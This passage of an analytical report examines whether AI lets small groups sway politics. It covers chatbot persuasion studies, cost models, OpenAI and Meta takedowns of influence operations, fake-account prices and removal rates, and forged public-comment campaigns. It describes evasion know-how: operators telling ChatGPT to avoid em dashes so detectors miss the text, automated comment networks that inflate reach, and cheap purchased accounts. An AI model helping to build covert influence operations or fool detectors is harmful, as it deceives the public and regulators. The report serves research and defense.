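Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but if it is right, this pattern favors whichever side has more supporters who haven't yet acted.

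AI persuasion can gain more signatures for the side with more sympathizers to reach, which is often the majority. Suppose that each conversation with an AI raises the chance that someone signs a petition by 20 percentage points. An activist group whose 1,000 members all have the conversation gains 200 signatures, or fewer if most of them would have signed anyway. A cause with a million sympathizers gains 2,000 even if only 1 percent of them have it. However, someone has to identify and contact the million people first, and signing a petition is much easier than joining a strike or attending a hearing.

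### Finding people who will talk

All of these studies paid people to take part. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told The Spokesman-Review that getting people even to engage with such chatbots would be very hard outside experiments.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided and invited them to ask an AI assistant about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the story doesn't compare the voters who were texted with similar voters who weren't, so the assistant's effect is unknown.

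The response rate was about 0.9 percent, and two other sources give similar figures. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent. When Chen and colleagues advertised a $1 payment for talking to a chatbot, 73 of the 8,253 Meta users who saw the ad wrote at least two messages, or 0.9 percent. The three rates aren't strictly comparable, since one counts texts and the others count people, and a reply can be a single word.

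AI does little to raise these rates. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. Cheaper texting could lower the rates. A Democratic technology group told NPR that campaigns had made texting less effective by overusing it, and one Ohio voter said she got up to five political texts a day and found them very annoying.

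In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued in November that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. That is a fair description of the record, but campaigns have reasons to keep quiet. Vector Political told NPR that its clients don't want to give away a competitive secret and aren't sure how the public would react.

### Persuasion through chatbots people already use

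A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, but people mostly use the chatbot to talk about things other than politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* measured how much that matters. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters a custom-built assistant. For some voters, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose this topic because everyday questions about jobs and money often lead to it.

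Even so, the assistant raised the topic in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the people it was supposed to persuade had never encountered the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the home screen, but 40 percent still never encountered it.

Eight weeks of AI persuasion moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. One open conversation about basic income moved support by 21 points.

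More chances to argue might not have made the assistant more persuasive, since participants whose habits gave it more than twice as many were no more persuaded than the rest. The assistant typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open version, and passing remarks may be too weak to change people's minds. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

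Few people start political conversations with AI themselves. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in 0.01 percent the user asked whom to vote for.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that gaining one supporter costs $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. The estimates come from survey experiments in which the two methods were about equally persuasive. Both raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first, and by about 5 points when measured a month later. The $74 figure is the $3.68 cost of a chatbot conversation divided by 0.05, the increase after a month.

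If ads lose 99 percent of this effect outside a survey, as the researchers assume, the remaining effect is 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one person costs $100.

The 1 percent that survives was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals the researchers consulted, whose median answer was 14 percent. The researchers also used the higher of two ad prices, since Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. Other reasonable assumptions give very different results:

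| Method | Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through ordinary Meta ads | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through ordinary Meta ads | 50% | $147 |
| Video ad at $50 per thousand views | 1% | $100 |
| Video ad at $50 per thousand views | 14% | $7 |
| Video ad at Google's prices | 1% | $5 to $16 |

At the experts' median estimate, ads cost about a tenth as much per supporter as chatbots. The trial used models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models might do better. But a model with twice the lasting effect would still cost $37 per supporter.

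### From conversations to an electorate

If 2 percent of an electorate has such a conversation, and 1.9 points of the effect last, average opinion moves by 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. The 2 percent figure is optimistic, because at the response rates above, a campaign would have to contact every voter more than twice, and the second message would have to work as well as the first.

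| Share of the electorate that talks to the AI | Shift right after the conversations | Shift about 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 2% | 0.26 points | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 1.29 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 6.45 points | 0.95 points |

These points measure agreement rather than votes, so the number of people who switch sides can be smaller or larger than the average shift suggests. Someone who moves from 45 to 58 has changed sides, but someone who moves from 20 to 33 still opposes the policy.

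The basic income experiment offers a rough way to convert shifts in opinion into changes in ballot support. Its open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, and moved support on the hypothetical ballot by 21 percentage points. At that ratio, the 0.04-point shift would change the stated position of about 650 people in an electorate of a million, which could decide a very close referendum. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so fewer people would probably switch on a better-known issue, and an election turns on many issues at once. The estimate also ignores that opponents could send their own chatbot to the same voters.

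Campaigns differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade each person. The AI moved opinions less than twice as far as professional canvassers did, but one campaign can easily reach ten times as many people as another. Canvassers who talked to 10 percent of an electorate would initially move average opinion by about 0.69 points, five times as much as an AI that talked to 1 percent.

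### Who already has an audience

A small group saves a great deal of labor by using AI. At $20 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs $4.67 in wages, compared with about 5 cents for a model. But a group with no audience still has to spend about $3.63 on ads for each person who talks to the model. A party with an up-to-date contact list might find people for 50 cents each.

| | Cost per conversation with paid staff | Cost per conversation with AI |
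|---|---|---|
| Small group without an audience | $8.30 | $3.68 |
| Party with a contact list | $5.17 | $0.55 |

Both sides save the same $4.62, but the group's cost falls by 56 percent and the party's by 89 percent. In Tullock's contest model, if both sides have equal stakes, the group's chance of winning drops from 38 percent to 13 percent. The wage and the party's 50 cents are made-up figures, and the party would eventually run out of people on its list who are willing to talk.

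A dominant party may need AI less than its opponents do. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Software like this can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than a long-shot campaign's volunteers could manage, so even a 1 percent response rate is an improvement for a candidate who would otherwise reach almost nobody.

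A small group can also try to reach people without paying for an audience, by running fake accounts or recruiting volunteers who bring their own contacts. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Zohran Mamdani used chatbots to organize volunteers and attract social media influencers in the New York mayoral race.

Majorities already have an audience of this kind in their members' friends, relatives and coworkers. The persuaders in the debater experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can work unusually well within existing relationships. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise counts building relationships and shaping what whole groups take for granted as part of persuasion, and a short text debate measures neither. A useful next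 experiment would give supporters AI help in writing to people they know, and compare their results with those of a campaign's chatbot writing to similar people.

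## Do fake accounts reach real people?

A group that can't afford ads can try to build an audience with fake accounts. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from takedowns, in which a platform or an AI company removes the accounts behind an influence operation and sometimes publishes what it found. These reports show that influence operations now routinely use generative AI, but many still reach few people. Several of the exceptions had help that AI didn't provide, such as an existing following, an advertising budget or a news site that ran their articles.

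### How companies find and rate operations

AI companies and social media platforms see different parts of an operation. OpenAI can read what an operator asks ChatGPT to write, then search the internet for the same words. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can see which accounts share devices or act together, and how many followers they have. The two companies also exchange tips.

Meta says in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it removes networks that use false identities to mislead people about who is behind them, whether they are foreign or domestic and regardless of what they post. A lobby that campaigns under its own name doesn't break this rule, however much AI it uses. Takedowns therefore cover only small groups' deceptive activity.

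OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo introduced in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) so that investigators could compare operations as they found them. The seven examples below are operations OpenAI described between October 2025 and August 2026.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Data Center Bandwagon", "Tech and Tariffs" |
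| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "Stop News" |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food" (high end), International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "No Bell", "Trolling Stone" (both low end) |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people | None |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

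The scale ranks operations by where their content spread, not by how many people saw it. An article on a little-read regional news site can put an operation in Category 4, while one whose post got 150,000 views can stay in Category 3.

### Six accounts and one prompt

The clearest evidence on what determines reach comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In the operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", people used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for other accounts with no declared connection to it. One operator got seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. The least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57.

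The same model wrote all six tweets at once, so the use of AI can't explain the difference in view counts. Follower counts explain much of it but perhaps not all, since the most viewed tweet got over 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed, from an account with about 725 times as many followers. The tweets' wording also varied, and six tweets are a small sample. Still, an operator with only accounts like the smallest would need more than 2,600 of them to match the largest account's views.

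Operators without a following have mostly done badly. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a campaign, apparently run by a Russian marketing company, that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticized Ukraine. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. Its videos did better. Fifty on YouTube drew about 255,000 views in total, and those on TikTok got anywhere from 87 to 63,300. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone re-shared the videos or that the media cited them.

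Two Chinese-linked campaigns did even worse, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). "Data Center Bandwagon" posted comments and cartoons blaming data centers for Americans' rising electricity bills, and "Tech and Tariffs" attacked US trade and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, which is for activity on a single platform, although the report mentions posts on several, so the grades involve some judgment.

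OpenAI has a reason to exaggerate the threat, because it needs data centers and because accounts that interacted with the second campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. This makes its finding of almost no engagement more believable. Exposing the campaigns could hurt people who really are worried about their electricity bills, if developers dismiss their complaints as Chinese propaganda.

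### Borrowing an audience from the news

The two operations that OpenAI rated highest had tiny followings on social media but placed articles on news sites. One of them, "No Bell", likely came from Russia. Its largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but African news websites ran many of its articles under the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. His photo on one site matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

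The "Trolling Stone" operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom the Argentine authorities had arrested. Its operators published articles on Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, then had fake accounts comment, mostly on those articles. One set of instructions called for 20 posts a day from each account. A typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions of any kind. Some regional news outlets did publish the operation's articles, though OpenAI could not tell how the articles were accepted.

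That uncertainty matters because OpenAI has misjudged this kind of evidence before. In 2024 it put "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add articles to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

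Other operators have tried to invent a respectable source. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and a professor of food science appeared as an expert on migration. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong names.

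ChatGPT played a small part in this. The operators mainly used it to write posts promoting the website, and those posts typically got few views. They had also built Telegram channels with around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and some of these channels occasionally mentioned the institute. OpenAI thought the institute mattered more as a front the operators could use later than for its current audience.

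### Twelve networks on Facebook and Instagram

Meta found that every covert influence network it described in August 2026 used generative AI. Some operators used it only for profile photos, while others had largely automated their output. Meta's report gives audience figures for 12 networks, several of which also operated on other platforms. The account column combines Facebook and Instagram accounts, and a dash means Meta gave no figure.

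| Origin and main targets | Accounts | Pages | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: France, UK, Australia, Iran and others | 1,259 | 4 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| France and Spain: France and francophone Africa | 14 | 24 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Iran: Azerbaijan | 111 | 7 | 23,600 | 77,200 | – |
| Iran: United States | 35 | 0 | – | 79,400 | – |
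| Russia: Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East, Africa | 16 | 24 | 64,600 | – | $27,600 |
| Russia: Armenia and its diaspora | 38 | 13 | 9,600 | 10,400 | – |
| Iran: Nigeria, South Africa and others | 34 | 13 | 12,800 | 4,200 | – |
| Russia: Hungary | 6 | 4 | 15,200 | – | $1,400 |
| Russia: Moldova, US, Ukraine, Africa | 83 | 58 | 8,000 | 900 | – |
| Russia: EU and Ukraine | 14 | 7 | 1,300 | – | – |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria: US and Europe | 88 | 0 | – | 500 | – |
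| Russia: France and other Western countries (Burke Institute) | 15 | 9 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

The number of fake accounts in a network doesn't reliably indicate the size of its audience. The network from Ukraine and Bulgaria had 88 accounts and about 500 Instagram followers, while the one from France and Spain had 14 accounts, 24 pages and about 184,200 page followers. All 12 networks used AI, including the one with about 500 followers, so using AI doesn't guarantee a large audience. Some used it more than others, and Meta didn't measure whether heavier use brought more followers.

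Spending doesn't reliably predict reach either. The French and Spanish network spent about 12 cents on ads per page follower, while the Burke Institute's operators spent at least $16 per follower on Facebook and Instagram. The French and Spanish network first ran patriotic ads with no political content to attract real people, then put political posts in their feeds.

The Israeli network is the best evidence in the report for the view that AI favors small groups. Meta thinks it was a for-hire business with several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, to make the posts look popular and get Instagram to show them to more people. The operators called this system "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, though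 it spent only about $100 on ads.

Attracting that many followers through advertising would have cost about $29,000, at 12 cents each. If most of them were real people, the AI-written comments may have replaced that spending. But Meta didn't estimate how many were real or how many followed because of the comments.

Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, shows that producing a lot of material does not guarantee that people will see it. By late 2024 its operators were flooding platforms with crude ads that contained no links and built no audience. Meta says its systems usually blocked these ads before anyone saw them. In 2026 the operators continued to post in bulk but also started smaller, more varied campaigns, including some of those in the table.

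### What fake accounts cost

Almost any group can afford to buy fake accounts. Many platforms require text-message verification to open an account, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge for it. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo identification. At those prices, the five activists in the earlier example could have verified 1,000 American personas for about $260, or 1,000 Japanese ones for about $4,930.

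In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying a fake account also rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*. Users of these apps can see which country an account's phone number comes from, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. The paper did not find a similar rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can easily comment on another's politics. The researchers think influence operations probably caused the increases, but the prices don't identify the buyers.

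Ready-made accounts can cost even less than a verification. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested the market for fake accounts and comments in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for a NATO-affiliated research center in Latvia. An Instagram account cost less than one euro cent on average, an X account just over one cent and a Facebook account about nine cents. They also bought 17,442 fake comments on their own test ads for €121.

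These prices make follower and view counts hard to trust. At 0.8 cents per account, someone could buy 248,000 Instagram accounts to follow a page for about €2,000. According to an older study that the University of Cambridge cites, €10 bought about 90,000 fake views in 2022, so the 255,000 YouTube views of "Stop News" would have cost less than €30. There is no evidence that either operation bought its numbers, but an outsider could not tell real influence from a small purchase.

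Fake accounts are also plentiful. Meta removed about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It reported them under fraud rather than politics, and thinks someone was probably letting them age before selling or using them. At the average price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, the accounts would have been worth about €49,000 in total. A buyer could have used them for political work as easily as for scams, though Meta did not report any political use.

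### Can platforms detect accounts that AI runs?

Detectors that look for signs of machine writing are easy to defeat. The operator behind "No Bell" asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one of the operation's articles after someone had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence, which a more careful editor would have avoided.

Meta looks for fake accounts mainly by their behavior, such as posting the same message within moments of each other or running in large numbers on a few devices. Better writing does not hide these patterns. Meta says that this approach still works against operations that use AI, and that it found all the networks in its report through behavior, technical clues and who was connected to whom.

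This evidence is weaker than it appears because the report leaves out any network that hid its behavior well enough. The report would look much the same whether Meta had caught 90 percent of networks or 10 percent. Meta also expects its advantage to shrink as operators adopt AI agents, though it has not yet seen them use agents at scale.

An outside test had less favorable results. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement for their own non-political posts, identified 30,011 accounts that supplied it, and checked five weeks later which accounts were still there.

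| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |

The average of about 50 percent was the highest since the tests began, up from 13 percent in 2024. But most of the fake accounts on Meta's two platforms remained. Removing an account also doesn't necessarily remove the fake engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the accounts, yet about 70 percent of the fake engagement was still visible after four weeks.

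Removing basic fake accounts costs their operator very little. Someone who ran 1,000 of them on X and lost 820 could replace those for about €11. Losing accounts with a year of history and a following would hurt an operator more, because they take time to rebuild. The slowly built personas that Schroeder and colleagues expect in future swarms would be harder to find, but removing them would also do more damage to the operation.

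The accounts in this test mostly provided paid likes, views and stock comments. A persona that chats convincingly with strangers might survive longer. The same NATO-affiliated study includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells detection services. It found that newer fake accounts use AI-generated text and images to blend into real conversations. The University of Cambridge mentions a botnet of 1,140 X accounts that held automated conversations. Researchers uncovered that botnet, so accounts of this kind can sometimes be detected.

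Defenders are automating their work too. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI agents to investigate foreign manipulation. Meta found the dormant Pakistani accounts even though they had almost no activity to analyze. Software had apparently given them combinations of Hindi names that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use, and their registration details were unusual.

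A fairer test of detection would put a known number of AI-run personas on each platform, with the company's consent and in conversations about harmless subjects. Researchers could then measure how many the company found, how long it took, and how many real users, such as members of a genuine movement, it removed by mistake.

### What takedowns leave out

Researchers might be able to use ecologists' method for counting fish to estimate how many operations the companies miss. Suppose Meta found 12 operations, OpenAI found 8, and 4 were on both lists. Meta would have found half of OpenAI's cases, so if the two searched independently, Meta's 12 operations should be about half of the total. The total would then be about 24, including about 8 that neither company had found.

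The companies don't search independently. OpenAI began looking into "No Bell" after a lead from Meta, and Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared information. Sharing leads makes the two lists overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate would also miss operations that use neither company's products.

Figures from a single platform can also understate an operation's size. The Burke Institute's network had only a few hundred followers on Facebook and Instagram, but one of the Telegram channels that OpenAI found may have had 20,000.

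The companies also do not publish comparable data, and someone who judged them by their public reports could easily rank them backward. X released no updates on its enforcement during the period that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues studied, but it removed 82 percent of the fake accounts in their test. TikTok published the most detail and removed 4 percent. It took fake activity off the posts that the researchers reported but left similar activity on posts they had not reported.

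Low engagement doesn't rule out influence, because an operation may need to convince only a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek a wide audience but misses those that build relationships or join communities. It gives the example of a business, exposed by Anthropic in April 2025, that used fake personas to promote its clients' politics. The paper proposes that investigators also look at individual conversations between people and AI, and at the information that AI models contain.

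Some operators do target journalists and officials directly. The people behind the Iranian network aimed at the United States messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to suggest working together. None agreed, a Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", which is more than state-backed campaigns usually achieve.

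A Russian campaign tried to manufacture evidence of public opinion. In Moldova, it ran surveys with leading questions under the name of a fictitious research institute and advertised the results as reliable statistics. In the United States, it placed an article praising the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev on a site that publishes for payment, promoted the article with ads, and surveyed Americans about whether they liked him. Meta doesn't report whether any of this worked, and follower counts wouldn't show whether an official had believed a survey.

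### Who ran the networks

Seven of Meta's 12 networks had Russian links, counting one from France and Spain whose freelancers were probably working for Russian individuals. Three came from Iran, one from Israel, and one from Ukraine and Bulgaria. Meta often traced a network only to people in a country, so it did not establish that governments were behind all of them.

Contractors did much of the work. The Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, has helped run Doppelganger. ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded, ran two of the other networks, one of them with a public relations firm. Doppelganger and an ANO Dialog network used the same outside contractor. OpenAI thinks a private Chinese technology company ran "Data Center Bandwagon" for provincial governments. Part of "Trolling Stone" came from a for-hire operator in Pakistan.

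Small teams are therefore doing a lot of this work, but often for a client, such as a government, that gains whatever influence they produce. Rybar had prepared sales pitches for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year and included local agents and large events as well as online accounts. OpenAI found no sign that any of this had taken place on the ground. A poor activist group could afford the software for such a plan, but not the agents and events.

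Selling simple fake engagement is a much smaller business. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced about $265,000 in payments over two years to one Russia-based provider and about $124,000 to one in the UK. Vendors of this size will sell to anyone, including a small group with a few hundred euros.

The network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, which Meta linked to a Ukrainian expatriate, is the closest match in Meta's report to a small independent group, though Meta doesn't say whether anyone was paying for it. The network used language models to write articles for a set of fake local news sites, invented journalists to sign them, and used two clusters of accounts to spread them. The articles supported Ukraine's military and criticized politicians the network considered pro-Russian. As expected, AI let a few people do this work without a large staff, but only about 500 accounts followed the network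 on Instagram.

One case isn't enough to conclude that independent groups generally fail, especially since they may be the hardest to find. Meta and OpenAI have good reasons to concentrate on foreign governments and large networks. Five people using 50 fake accounts to try to block a housing development might never attract an investigator's attention. They also wouldn't need 248,000 followers, because the decision might rest with a dozen council members who read the comments themselves.

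## Do officials mistake volume for public opinion?

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for over 17 million people in Southern California. In 2025 it received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules meant to shift the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. It usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. On June 6 its board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

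The rules would have set targets for electric heaters, rising to 90 percent of sales by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas heater without banning them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs by 2053. The health savings come to roughly $55 a year for each resident, a small, scattered benefit that Olson thought people would rarely organize to defend. Many households expected to pay more for a new heater, so the costs were partly scattered too. The region's gas utility, SoCalGas, had far more at stake than any household and campaigned against the rules.

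The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the company, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people. Klink did not answer questions about who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company, but nobody has shown that the parent company funded the campaign.

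### How many of the emails were genuine?

District staff asked 172 of the named senders whether they had written. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were unauthorized. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't, since people who discovered someone had used their names may have been especially likely to answer. Without assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, the district can conclude only that between 2 and 99 percent of the 172 emails were unauthorized.

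The campaign's response rate is also inconclusive. If each email came from a different person, about 4 percent of the people CiviClick contacted took part, more than four times the share who answered the AI texts in Wisconsin. But CiviClick contacted people from its own database of advocates, who may have been more willing to act than the Wisconsin voters, who were chosen because they were undecided.

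Some of the emails were at least careless. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, but that isn't proof of forgery, because advocacy software can send letters on people's behalf with their consent.

It is also unclear whether AI was involved. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, although it sells AI tools for personalizing messages. A Sierra Club campaigner was highly skeptical of the denial. If the denial is true, the campaign best known as an example of AI swaying a regulator used only ordinary campaign software.

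Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation by March 2026, and neither seems to have announced one since. Investigators could demand CiviClick's records, which might show who had agreed to send emails and how the company wrote them.

### Would the rules have passed without the emails?

The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, so the emails needed to sway only two votes to be decisive. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed in a sponsored trade article that the emails had made a massive difference, but consultants have a reason to exaggerate their successes.

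The board had other reasons to reject the rules. Most members cited costs to homeowners and a lack of electrical infrastructure, according to McLaughlin (2025). The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, in person or online, and many also worried about costs. Board members could have reached the same decision after hearing only from people known to be real.

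Klink said that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, found that a consultant for BizFed, a business group, had drafted some of these objections. Five local government bodies sent the consultant's letters almost word for word, and four local bodies passed a resolution the consultant wrote, which wrongly called the rules a ban.

To do this, BizFed needed contacts in city halls, not AI or forged names. Established groups are much more likely to have such contacts than a handful of activists with a language model. A letter from a city council may also impress a regulator more than hundreds of emails from strangers.

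### Why effort makes a message informative

Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, their senders made up only about 0.1 percent of the district's residents. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained why officials can still learn something from such a small minority.

In Lohmann's model, each person knows something about how a policy affects them and can take an action that requires time or effort, such as protesting, before a leader decides. People with mild complaints stay home because acting isn't worth the trouble. A large turnout is therefore evidence that the policy is hurting many people badly, including some who didn't act.

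Some people would protest a policy whatever its effects. A sensible leader subtracts these committed opponents from the total number of protesters and changes course only if enough other people have protested. If 500 people write to oppose every gas rule, the regulator learns nothing new from the first 500 letters. The leader can still make mistakes, partly because people with useful information may leave the protesting to others.

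AI can make comments a weaker sign of how much people care, even when every commenter is honest. Someone who spends an evening writing to a regulator probably cares about the rule, but someone who spends ten seconds approving an AI draft may not. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement depends on some effort to show that people mean what they say. If AI reduces that effort to zero, he said, officials can't tell what matters to the public.

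A British service called Objector shows how this can happen without fake citizens. It scans planning applications near a user's home, ranks the possible grounds for objecting, and drafts letters and speeches. The couple in Kent who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours fighting one application. Their software could help people with a serious grievance who don't have that much time, but it also makes it harder to tell how serious a grievance is.

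### What a possible forger does to the evidence

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that most people object to a rule and that they don't. A flood of comments arrives with probability 0.8 if most people object and 0.05 if they don't. After seeing a flood, the regulator should believe that most people object with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) = 94%

Now suppose someone fakes a flood half the time, whatever the public thinks. If most people object, the regulator sees no flood only when the real one fails to appear and the forger is also inactive, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A flood therefore arrives with probability 0.9. If most people don't object, the same reasoning gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The regulator's belief after seeing a flood should now be only

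0.9 / (0.9 + 0.525) = 63%

If the inbox is quiet, the regulator should put the chance that most people object at 17 percent, with or without a forger, because the forger halves the chance of a quiet inbox whether or not most people object.

Suppose the regulator wants to be at least 75 percent sure that most people object before dropping the rule. The results then depend on whether the regulator allows for forgery:

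| | Chance of dropping a rule that most people oppose | Chance of dropping a rule that most people don't oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No forger | 80% | 5% |
| Forger, and the regulator trusts every flood | 90% | 52.5% |
| Forger, and the regulator allows for forgery | 0% | 0% |

If a regulator trusts every flood, the forger wins whenever it acts, which is the official's version of synthetic consensus. A regulator who allows for forgery can't be fooled, but also stops responding to real floods, because 63 percent is below the 75 percent needed. A majority that used to stop bad rules 80 percent of the time by writing in can no longer stop any that way. The same would happen if the forger were active only about a quarter of the time, rather than half.

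Officials who discount all public comments harm a scattered majority more than a small organized group. Ten firms can still send lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, but ten million consumers have little to offer except their numbers. An industry that faked letters could therefore benefit if officials came to distrust public comments in general, even if they ignored every fake.

Honest use of AI could have a similar effect. Suppose nobody forges anything, but AI raises the probability of a flood to 95 percent when most people object and to 40 percent when only a motivated minority does. After a flood, the regulator should be 70 percent sure that most people object, up from before but also too low to stop the rule.

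These probabilities are invented, and real regulators can read the comments as well as count them. But any regulator with reason to suspect forgery would be wrong to conclude 94 percent.

### Fake and disputed comments elsewhere

There is better evidence of forgery in a case from the San Francisco Bay Area. Air regulators there were considering when to enforce rules that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Opponents sent letters through Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI. Ten people whose names were on the letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't sent them.

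According to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), at least 85 of the letters came from a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't answer questions about how it used the money. Some of the disputed emails dated from 2025, before the donation, so the donation may not have paid for them.

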